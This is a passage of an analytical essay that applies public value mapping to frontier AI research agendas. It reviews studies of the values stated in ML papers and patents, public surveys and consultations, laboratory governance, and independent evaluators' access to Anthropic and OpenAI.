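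Within each setting, one version mentioned no problem. The others described a biased algorithm, an algorithm whose workings officials could not see, or a loss of human contact. Respondents were randomly assigned a version, so any average difference between the groups should come from the text. They then rated their feelings about the government's use of the algorithm, their trust in its decisions and its effect on the quality of services, each on a scale from −10 to 10. They also rated how much the algorithm's use would affect them personally, on a seven-point scale. The table gives the average change in each rating compared with people whose version mentioned no problem.

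| Problem described | Feelings | Trust | Service quality | Personal impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 | −0.26 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 | −0.14 |
| Lack of human responsiveness | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.73 | −0.17 |

Bias lowered the ratings most, by 0.23 to 0.31 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Lack of transparency lowered the first three ratings by 0.16 to 0.21, somewhat less than the "one-quarter" in the paper's summary. The loss of human contact had a statistically clear effect only on feelings.

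Conservatives initially liked the algorithms more than liberals did, but the problems lowered both groups' ratings by similar amounts. The two settings did not differ clearly either. But differences are harder to detect in smaller groups, so the experiment is weak evidence that there are none.

Schiff and colleagues treat public opinion as arguably the most important way to judge whether public value failure has occurred. This is hard to reconcile with Bozeman's distinction between opinions and values, and an average effect cannot establish a consensus. A drop of 1.5 points could mean that everyone minded bias a little, or that a minority minded it a lot and the rest did not care. The experiment does show that people can object to bias and secrecy in systems they don't expect to face themselves, which fits the idea of a public value.

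The method would transfer to research agendas better than the results. Researchers could give people randomly varied descriptions of a laboratory's priorities and see which ones they object to. But applying the experiment's ranking to research agendas would be a mistake. Respondents were judging a public authority against duties like a court's duty to treat defendants fairly and explain its decisions, whereas a company choosing its next research project isn't deciding anyone's case. The experiment also took the use of AI as given, while a research agenda affects what kinds of AI will exist. It did not cover who captures the benefits or how far ahead decision-makers look, and people answered more than three years before the release of ChatGPT.

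### Objections to the framework itself

Critics have found Bozeman's approach hard to apply even to public programmes. Patrick Roberts, reviewing Bozeman's 2007 book *Public Values and Public Interest*, argues that the main weakness of public interest theory is that it is difficult to apply to particular cases, whereas economic ideas yield predictions that researchers can measure and sometimes prove false. Roberts credits Bozeman with first steps towards a remedy, but Fukumoto and Bozeman's *Public Values Theory* (2019) still named identifying public values as one of three problems in the field. Analysts of breast cancer research could at least use the death rate. Frontier AI has no single figure for "public safety", so two careful analysts could choose different measures and reach opposite verdicts. They can reduce the problem by choosing the measures before looking at the evidence and reporting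 how much the answer depends on that choice.

Public values also conflict, and the framework has no weights for them. If a company publishes a model's trained parameters, more people can benefit from it and more people can misuse it. Someone has to weigh shared prosperity against public safety. Researchers can measure how the public makes such tradeoffs. *Public Perceptions of the Administrative Values Tradeoff* (Jo, 2024) did this for efficiency and participation in public organisations. But an average preference is not always a good guide, since a majority may care little about a minority's rights. Cost-benefit analysis supplies weights, but they favour people who can pay more. In a public value analysis, it is usually better to report a serious conflict than to hide it inside a total score.

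The lack of weights leaves room for the analyst's own politics. Someone who distrusts large companies will easily find benefit hoarding, while someone who admires them will find prosperity. Roberts asks whether social science should stick to claims that evidence can test or should also propose ideals for politics, and places Bozeman firmly on the side of ideals. Taking the values from laws and surveys leaves less room for bias, as does using a second reader. Ribeiro and Shapira had another coder check a tenth of their patents, and the two coders agreed closely (a score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This check catches careless reading but not slanted categories, because both coders use the same ones.

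Economists who follow Wolf would object that a verdict of failure encourages the government to step in before anyone has asked whether it would do better. Bozeman's followers can fairly reply that many of their cases, including breast cancer and climate science, are about public programmes that disappointed. But the twelve operations don't include comparing a flawed arrangement with a realistic public alternative. A ministry that took over a laboratory's agenda might choose worse projects, or mainly military ones. Nelson's answer is that American states should try different rules for AI and learn from the results, accepting that some will fail. This is sensible for rules about how people use AI, but it helps less with research agendas, because a laboratory that serves the whole world can't easily run a different agenda for each state.

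The same difficulty arises between countries. Bozeman surveyed Americans, and Nelson says that public values are not universal and come from the history of particular communities. Any verdict on frontier AI that rests on American sources should therefore be read as a verdict by American standards. An analyst can name the society whose values are in use and repeat the analysis for others. But a laboratory in California has one agenda, which could do well by American values and badly by Kenyan or Indian ones, and people in Kenya and India have no vote in California. International agreements such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which cover poverty, hunger, health and much else, offer a broader standard. But it was governments that agreed to these goals, and a government's agreement is weaker evidence of a public value than agreement among its citizens.

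### Trying the method on AI research

Company documents can contain public values even when their main purpose is commercial. Ribeiro and Shapira coded each synthetic biology patent for claims that the invention would benefit its owner and claims that it would benefit society. About 74% mentioned market or industrial opportunities. The most common public benefit was scientific advances, at 46%, followed by environmental sustainability at 30% and human health at 24%, while only one patent mentioned jobs.

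Counting scientific advances as a public benefit is generous, since Meyer criticised climate research for treating new knowledge as good in itself. Ribeiro and Shapira define a patent's public value as its *intended* contribution. An inventor who writes that a microbe will replace petroleum is expressing a hope, and may have good commercial reasons to do so.

"Public value mapping for AI", a project at University College London (UCL) led by Jack Stilgoe, is adapting the approach to AI. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, lists it in *Metascience Research Grants Successful Projects*. The project is developing ways to understand the value of AI-driven research, with AI for agriculture as its case study. Its partners include Google DeepMind and the United Nations Development Programme. DeepMind's involvement suggests that at least one frontier company considers the exercise legitimate.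 It also gives DeepMind a part in developing methods that people might later use to judge it, which is a good reason to publish the measures and data in full.

The team has since used the name Public Values in AI Research. In November 2025 it held three webinars on subjects including the values in machine learning papers, AI patents and AI safety research (Public Values in AI Research, *Public Values in AI Research Webinar Series*, 2025). One of the chairs, Tommaso Ciarli of the United Nations University, has also worked on a closely related study of farming. In the 2026 conference abstract *Who Benefits from AI in Agriculture?*, Rafols, Ciarli and colleagues set out to compare what AI researchers study with what societies want from agriculture.

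The design has two parts. The first, alignment, compares the distribution of research topics, drawn from publications and patents, with the distribution of needs, drawn from policy documents, news and social media. The second, appropriateness, concerns whether the research could work where people need it, given the local crops, climate, infrastructure and data. A tool that diagnoses plant disease from a phone photograph might match an urgent need in a region and still be useless there because farmers have no signal or its makers trained it on different crops.

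This improves on counting good intentions, because the evidence of need comes from outside the laboratory. But farmers who are poor, isolated or offline will appear less often in newspapers and on social media, so the measure may miss some of the people with the greatest needs. Policy documents may fill part of the gap. Rafols and colleagues' abstract describes methods but no results, and the UCL project does not appear to have published findings from its agriculture case yet.

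Agriculture is also an easier case than frontier AI. Farming has recognisable users, and governments have written thousands of pages about what they want from it. A general-purpose model might help with a crop disease, a tax return and a piece of malicious software. To measure alignment for such a model, researchers would need to compare its makers' agenda with almost everything a society needs, or choose a few needs and explain why those matter most.

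## What values do AI papers and patents state?

AI researchers usually explain in their papers why the work was worth doing, and inventors do much the same in patents. An analyst can read these explanations before anyone knows what the research has done for society. Ribeiro and Shapira coded the 97 synthetic biology patents in their study by hand. Studies of AI have since covered more than 250,000 papers and patents, mostly by training software to classify the text.

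### Highly cited machine learning papers

In the best-known study, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues annotated only 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose highly cited work because it reflects what the field rewards and influences what other researchers do next.

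Six annotators read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all. They recorded how the authors justified the project, which values each sentence promoted, whether the authors discussed possible harm, and who employed and funded them. In this study, a "value" is any property that people consider desirable in machine learning research, such as speed, which is much broader than a public value. The team started with seven ethical principles and user rights, added others as they found them, and merged near-synonyms to reach a final list of 59.

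The most common values were performance (in 96% of papers), generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. The annotators also graded how well each paper connected its work to a need in society.

| Connection to a societal need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No mention of a need | 68% |
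| Names a need but does not justify the connection | 17% |
| Justifies the connection to some extent | 11% |
| Justifies the connection rigorously | 4% |

Only 15% of the papers gave any real argument that the work would meet a social need. One paper discussed negative effects, another mentioned that they were possible, and the other 98 did not mention them, although some of those papers concerned face-swapping or identifying people in images.

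These grades are fairly reliable. Pairs of annotators graded 40% of the papers independently, and their agreement scored 0.60 for societal need and 0.79 for harm, where 1 is perfect. They agreed less about which values a paper contained (0.45), so the exact percentages for individual values are less reliable than the broad ranking.

Birhane and colleagues did not apply Bozeman's framework, but the pattern they found is close to the earliest logic model of cancer research, in which good science led to unspecified good outcomes. Performance and novelty also resemble the "science values" that Logar thought had too much weight in conventional chemistry. Still, a paper on a faster algorithm may not need a paragraph about society. Many of the most cited papers describe general methods, and their authors could not have listed every use.

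Birhane and colleagues also argue that the field defines its values in ways that concentrate power. Their best evidence is about efficiency. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency valued needing few resources. Many authors presented evidence that efficiency made larger models or datasets possible, but none presented evidence that it would help people with little computing power. Who benefits from a method, however, doesn't depend only on its inventors' motives. A method that halves the cost of training also helps a small university group, even if its inventors only wanted to train a larger model.

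The evidence on company ties is more direct, because it comes from affiliations and funding statements.

| Share of the highly cited papers | 2008–09 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one author from a company | 24% | 55% |
| At least one author from a large technology company | 13% | 47% |
| Company author or company funding | 45% | 79% |

Universities were still involved in 81% of the later papers, which means that much of the growth came from collaborations between companies and universities. A company tie doesn't show that the company chose the topic, and the study cannot separate the effect of corporate money from the field's existing emphasis on performance.

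### Newer and larger collections

The newest of these papers are now seven years old. NeurIPS has since introduced statements about broader impacts, in 2020, so the share of leading papers that ignore harm is probably now below 98%. The statements may have had little effect, however. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which researchers often opted out of the statements, wrote very little, or focused on the benefits.

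Markus and colleagues' own study covers 101,919 papers posted on the field's main preprint server from 2014 to 2024. They trained a classifier on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise societal concerns, including principles such as fairness and topics such as healthcare. They also used a language model to extract each paper's main research question. About 12% of the questions were societal, and attention to society rose and fell over the decade without a clear trend.

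This is not a replication of the 15% figure, because a paper could justify its connection to healthcare very well and still ask a purely technical question. The newer collection includes a category called Computers and Society, which should raise the share, and leaves out the server's separate machine learning category. Still, the newer collection gives no sign that the public debate about AI after 2022 turned technical research as a whole towards society's problems.

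The authorship of societal work did change. Markus and colleagues classified each author by the fields of their earlier publications, then compared teams of only computer scientists and engineers with mixed teams.

| | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of societal sentences from computer-science-only teams | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Share from teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars but no natural scientists | 25.7% | 3.8% |

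Computer-science-only teams wrote about three-quarters of the papers throughout, so their rise came from asking societal questions more often, not from writing a larger share of papers. They still asked a societal question in only 8% of their papers, compared with 35% for teams with social scientists. Selection must explain part of that gap, since a sociologist is more likely to join a project on hate speech than one on image compression. Some of the rise may come from labelling, because people who use computing to study society can count as computer scientists.

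It is mostly good news that computer scientists are taking up these questions, but the situation resembles breast cancer research, where new funders kept drawing on the same laboratory scientists and got a similar mix of projects. Engineers can measure whether a diagnostic model is equally accurate for black and white patients, but they are less likely to know why some of those patients never reach the clinic. Markus and colleagues did not test whether the questions matched what the public wanted, though they cite earlier work suggesting that researchers and the public often have different priorities.

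AI researchers have also become more open about their methods. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, analysed 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences, whose yearly output grew tenfold from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, the share of empirical papers that shared code and used open data rose from 11% to 64%. This openness helps science by making results easier to check, but researchers can also share the code for useless or harmful projects.

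### Public value expressions in AI patents

Patents have more room for claims about society because applicants usually describe the background to their invention and the problem it solves. *Large-Scale Text Analysis Using Generative Language Models* (Pelaez, Verma and colleagues, 2023) searched US AI patents for "public value expressions", statements that promise a benefit to people, organisations or ecosystems. Promises of higher profits for the owner or a more convenient product don't count.

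A direct expression of a public value connects the benefit to the invention. One patent, for example, describes a method for selecting participants for a programme to escape poverty. A contextual expression, such as a remark that human activity threatens aquatic environments, raises a public concern without connecting it to the invention.

The team collected 154,934 patents and applications filed from 2005 to 2022, which contained 5.4 million sentences. Nobody could read them all, so they worked in stages:

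1. They searched for 320 keywords, such as "human safety" and "privacy by design", and kept the 73,813 sentences that contained one.
2. They drew 10,000 of these, favouring sentences with the most telling keywords.
3. Three researchers labelled trial batches, argued about their disagreements and wrote guidelines.
4. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, labelled the 10,000 sentences using the guidelines and 14 worked examples, and gave a reason for each label.
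5. The team trained smaller, free models on 9,000 of these labels and tested them on the other 1,000, so that they could label the whole collection cheaply.

The third stage was harder than expected. The researchers agreed on 66%, 56% and 78% of sentences in their first three batches, and on 79% of a further 1,000. They found themselves contradicting their own earlier decisions, and attributed much of the difficulty to public value theory, which has no settled set of concepts. As a result, even people who know the theory well can disagree about whether a sentence expresses a public value.

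They agreed 95% of the time with GPT-4. Clearer guidelines explain some of the improvement, but GPT-4's written reasons may also have swayed the people checking it. Pelaez and colleagues call these reasons "persuasive" and consider that an advantage.

The smaller models' scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of the sentences a model flags that are public value expressions, and recall is the share of the real expressions that it finds. F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose a collection contains 100 real expressions, and a model flags 80 sentences, 72 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.72 and its F1 is 0.80. A model that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 would not be high.

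The best model scored 0.91 at telling public value expressions from other sentences, and 0.85 when it also had to separate direct from contextual ones. These scores are good, but the test sentences came from the keyword-rich sample, and real expressions are much rarer in the full collection. If a model wrongly flagged 2% of 5.4 million ordinary sentences, it would produce about 108,000 false positives, more than the keyword search had kept in total.

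Direct expressions of public value covered subjects including security, privacy, medical monitoring, disease risk, clean energy, economic development and bias in automated decisions. Pelaez and colleagues found these themes by analysing the reasons GPT-4 gave for 1,258 sentences. They don't report what share of AI patents contain a public value expression, so the study is better evidence that the method works than of how often inventors promise public benefits.

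### What a promise in a patent is worth

Pelaez used the same collection in *Do Societal Promises Influence Patent Value?* to study whether such promises go with more valuable patents. Patents with more public value expressions tended to have more related filings, legal claims, technology classes and citations from later patents. Researchers often use these measures as signs of a patent's technical or commercial value. Pelaez controlled for differences between industries, years and patent owners, so the result does not simply reflect big companies writing longer patents.

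Pelaez also interviewed 12 people, including patent attorneys, examiners and inventors, and describes a drafting practice called "societal value embedding". Applicants mention benefits to society partly because institutions expect it and partly because it can help them argue that an invention deserves a patent. Pelaez calls this a paradox, since applicants cite public benefits to support a process that mainly brings private rewards.

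The statistics don't show that the promises cause the value. A broad invention tends to fall into more technology classes and have more uses worth describing, and a careful attorney may write more claims as well as more about society. The interviews matter more than the cause for judging stated values, because if attorneys add public benefits as a drafting technique, a sentence about saving lives may be little evidence of why a company did the research.

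Some of these promises have a technical basis. In *Are Societal Promises in Science and Technology Substantiated?*, Pelaez examined 175,730 AI and nanotechnology patents and matched their technical classes to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Patents that stated public value were more likely to fall into classes relevant to the goals, while patents that stated private value were less likely to. Patents with statements that combined the two matched the goals most closely. This suggests that the promises are more than rhetoric and that commercial motives need not crowd out public ones.

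However, the test concerns only what an invention could do. A patent for detecting crop disease would pass whether its owner sold the tool to millions of farmers, priced it beyond their reach or never built it. Many patents never become products. To find out whether anyone benefited, an analyst would have to study the invention's users.

### Uses that the authors never mention

A paper can also serve a need it doesn't mention. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, reported better machine translation with less training computation. Researchers later used its central mechanism to predict the shapes of proteins, which helps in the search for new drugs. A study of the paper's stated values would have recorded performance and efficiency but missed the medical benefit.

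Harmful uses can be just as hard to see in the text. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) linked more than 19,000 papers from the main computer vision conference to over 23,000 patents that cited them. They counted a patent as related to surveillance if it contained certain indicator words. Among papers cited by any patent, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s.

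The team also read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely. About 90% of them described technology for extracting data about people, but the wording often hid this. Some authors defined "objects" to include human beings and then wrote only about objects. One paper on classifying objects did not mention people in its text, but tiny print in a figure listed "person" and "person sitting" among the categories.

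The 79% figure probably overstates how much of the research ended up in working surveillance systems. Patent applicants tend to list every conceivable use, and a citation may only acknowledge related work. Kalluri and colleagues also define surveillance broadly enough to include gathering almost any data that someone could link to a person, so a system that counts pedestrians to time traffic lights could qualify. Even so, tracing papers into patents revealed a use that many of the papers did not mention and that a count of stated values would have missed.

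### Research that companies do not publish

All these methods depend on available text, and frontier companies publish selectively. At its founding in 2015, OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world (*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2025). It has since released some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but it keeps the parameters of its most capable models private.

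Google DeepMind has published far more than its rivals but has become stricter about what it releases. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, and the fall was especially steep at Google DeepMind.

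Companies can have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how to make a model better at finding software flaws would help criminals as well as defenders. But commercial vetting biases the published record, because it removes the most valuable methods and the most embarrassing results. If a company's papers rarely discuss harm, an outsider can't tell whether its researchers ignored the subject or its reviewers held back papers that discussed it.

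The record is also uneven between companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counted 969 papers on generative AI from Google DeepMind, compared with 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. An analyst who relied on published papers would therefore know a fair amount about Google DeepMind's priorities but very little about OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

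## Who has a say in what frontier AI research pursues?

Papers and patents show some of what a laboratory has worked on, but not who chose the work or whether outsiders could have changed that choice. Three of Bozeman's criteria address these questions: values articulation and aggregation (whether people can get their values into decisions), imperfect public information (whether they can see enough to judge those decisions) and the public sphere (whether they can debate public values and act on them together). No published study appears to apply these criteria to the frontier laboratories, so any judgment has to use evidence gathered for other purposes.

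### What AI researchers want

Many AI researchers think companies have too much influence over their field. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They ran it from University College London, where one of them, Jack Stilgoe, leads the project on public value mapping.

The team collected 43,325 papers posted in four AI categories of a large preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024, and identified 165,226 authors. In June 2024 they emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who had started the survey within about a month. The analysis uses only the 4,260 completed responses, or 4.3% of the invitations.

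About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results describe academic opinion better than the views of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. The survey was only in English, and people who answer an unpaid survey about AI and society probably care more about the subject than those who don't.

A majority of survey respondents agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. On government funding, they clearly favoured AI for healthcare and education and were much less keen on military AI. But few named control of the field as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers to a question about what worried people most about AI, and the table gives some of the categories.

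| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development driven by profit | 3.2% |
| Lack of public involvement | 0.1% |

The low figure for existential risk is weaker evidence than O'Donovan and colleagues suggest when they present it as a corrective to the field of AI safety, which they think dwells on speculative dangers. The question allowed only one worry, so someone who wrote "misuse" may also think extinction is a real possibility. The coding also split up related answers. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, loss of human agency and unspecified fears about safety together make up as much as 12% of answers, about half the share that named some form of bad or careless use. And people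 answered in mid-2024, well before AI began to speed up AI research as much as it does now.

The 0.1% for public involvement, about four people, is consistent with an earlier report on the same survey. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", helping to decide how society uses AI but not what researchers build. Researchers also tended towards a "deficit model" of the public, which attributes people's worries to a lack of knowledge. Yet two-thirds agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the world.

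Involving the public late in development has a practical advantage, since most people can judge a diagnostic tool more easily than a proposal for a new training method. But by then a company has spent its money and built its team, and the public can only accept, restrict or refuse the product.

### What members of the public want

Researchers could in principle speak for the public. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public and found that both groups picked the same top three harms: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Tech Brew (2025) gives the researchers' figures as 77%, 65% and 59%.

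Researchers and the public disagreed much more about benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample from one, so the exact gaps mean little, but the gap on positive impact is too large to dismiss. Researchers could probably represent the public's fears quite well, but they would poorly represent people who doubt that the technology is worth having.

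Surveys also say little about what people would choose if they had time to think. Eleanor O’Keeffe of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied this with 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton. As O’Keeffe (2025), in *Making good*, explains, local community researchers helped to run workshops in which people learned about AI and acted out decisions about using it. The institute then drew up four expectations and developed them with participants. AI should be:

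- fair, and supportive of people's talents
- caring towards people and communities
- ambitious about humanity's needs, including those of future generations
- used only where it is necessary and works.

Participants were keen on AI for climate science, renewable energy and the diagnosis of major diseases. Some had lost relatives to cancer and thought sparing others the same loss was the clearest example of AI doing good. The Brixton group decided unanimously that AI should not diagnose mental health problems, in an area where people already wait a long time for care. Many doubted the good uses would ever arrive, because they expected companies to put profit first and didn't trust politicians to stop them.

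Discussion could also change the answer to a survey question. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a national survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 91% of people saw facial recognition in policing as broadly beneficial, as did 88% in Northern Ireland. But when a group in Belfast role-played deciding whether their own police service should use it, they felt unable to go ahead, mainly because they did not trust the existing police oversight. A company that relied on the poll would have concluded that it had public support.

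A group of 47 people who were willing to spend several sessions discussing AI cannot establish a British consensus, let alone an international one. The study is stronger evidence that ordinary people can form useful views about priorities. One participant had not known what AI was before the sessions. O'Keeffe also notes that British policy has moved away from such exercises. A Commons committee called for more public dialogue on AI in 2016, but the government's 2024 AI policy statements did not include the idea.

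### How companies consult the public

AI companies had done little to involve the public when Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people who worked at such companies and three outside experts for *Going public*, between September 2022 and January 2023. Most interviewees were already interested in public participation, yet many could describe only projects they had heard about. The most common method was to consult outside specialists, usually about product design.

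Interviewees said proper participation was expensive, nobody had specific responsibility for it, and companies did not reward staff for doing it. One recalled managers telling the team to "go back and get a different answer" after a project with members of the public. Another had brought people together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the company thought the exercise lacked focus and had no useful impact. Groves and colleagues concluded that participants gained no power over decisions and that the work had little lasting effect on the laboratories.

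Some later exercises did have an effect. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a small model to follow the resulting principles. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers. It then changed parts of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, where their views differed from OpenAI's.

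All these exercises were about a model's behaviour. Participants could influence how a chatbot talks about politics, but not whether the company spends its research money on automated programming or on tuberculosis. There appears to be no published case of a frontier laboratory starting, dropping or postponing a line of research because of a public consultation. Such a case may have gone unreported, since Groves's interviewees said companies had little reason to publicise this work.

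A reasonable explanation for the difference is that a company can translate "be impartial" into training data within weeks, whereas a research programme depends on hunches, scarce staff and results that nobody can foresee. But other fields include the public at this stage. Breast cancer campaigners had a vote on the panels that reviewed proposals for the US Defense Department's research programme, although its portfolio stayed heavily biological. The failure in frontier AI is mainly one of aggregation. People can say what they want from AI, and researchers have written it down, but no regular process brings it into a laboratory's choice of problems.

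### Who controls the laboratories

A few people formally control Anthropic. The company filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, and Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) describes the structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost all other matters, a single share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote.

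If every outside shareholder wanted Anthropic to do more medical research and less work on automating AI research, they still could not replace most of the directors, because the Trust chooses them. On nearly every other matter, the founders can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing this voting control. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

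The arrangement could serve public values, because directors who don't answer to ordinary investors are freer to delay a profitable but dangerous model, and trustees without shares have less to gain from releasing it. But it protects the company's mission from shareholders without giving anyone else a say in what the mission requires. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, existing trustees chose their successors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but under Delaware law the people it is supposed to benefit can't sue its directors for neglecting the public benefit unless they own a large enough stake in the company.

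OpenAI reaches a similar result by another route. Since October 2025 a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the directors of the company that does the research, and can remove them. The Foundation owned about a quarter of the company at the time, and Microsoft slightly more. Nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the nonprofit was not much of an outside check. (At Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, the two founders hold a majority of the votes.)

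Elected officials did influence OpenAI's structure. Because OpenAI began as a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge its reorganisation, and they obtained commitments before letting it proceed. One was that the company's directors would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. This commitment put a public value into the company's rules, but it depended on OpenAI's unusual history and covers how safely the company works more than what it works on.

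### What outsiders can find out

To judge a laboratory's agenda, a citizen would need to know roughly how it divides its staff and computing power. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, and gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Instead, it has given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access much like that of its own staff. Dmytro Sizov's October 2026 report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA describes this access as including company laptops, office space and internal tools, and mentions a comparison with the inspectors regulators place inside large banks.

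OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors, each with an agreed scope. Evaluators' rights to publish have improved quickly. As recently as June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's summary of its tests on the model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

| Arrangement | What evaluators could publish |
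|---|---|
| METR's tests for OpenAI, June 2026 | Only a text that OpenAI had approved |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Its main conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Its own reports, with redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, on which METR may comment |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

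The assessment of Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of such access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. They saw far more than any outsider could. A list from METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes the computing power used for training in each domain, the sort of figure that a study of the research agenda would need.

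METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to rely on METR's interpretation of it, even though METR reports that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

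Access did correct the public record in one case. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Without METR, nobody outside Anthropic could have known that the two versions differed. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and said publicly that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

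Critics doubt that METR can do much more. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will, and that the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Money is less of a concern, since METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months (*Updates*). Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports, but it is still a serious weakness that Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors.

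The evaluators' remit is also narrow. They study whether a company's models and practices are dangerous. No one is stationed at Anthropic or OpenAI to assess whether the research serves public health or shared prosperity.

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could help other developers move faster. If faster progress is dangerous, this secrecy protects the public as well as the company. The argument is much weaker against showing the material privately to public officials. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a letter with the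 same date and title, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

Anthropic may worry that if it shares the report with one legislature, dozens of others will want a copy, and one of them will leak it. That risk would justify strict conditions, such as letting a few members read the report in a secure room, but not withholding evidence from elected representatives that a private nonprofit can see. Of the three criteria, frontier AI fails most clearly on imperfect public information.

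### Do elections, regulators and customers already do this?

A defender of the present system could say that companies don't need to consult anyone about research because public values already influence them, as in most industries. Voters elect the governments that regulate companies, customers buy what they find useful, and everyone is free to argue.

Governments influence the laboratories, but much of this influence depends on the companies' consent. Anthropic says that about a month before it announced METR's access, it signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Britain's AI Security Institute still works with Anthropic and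 tests other companies' models before release, but it has no general legal power to make companies submit them.

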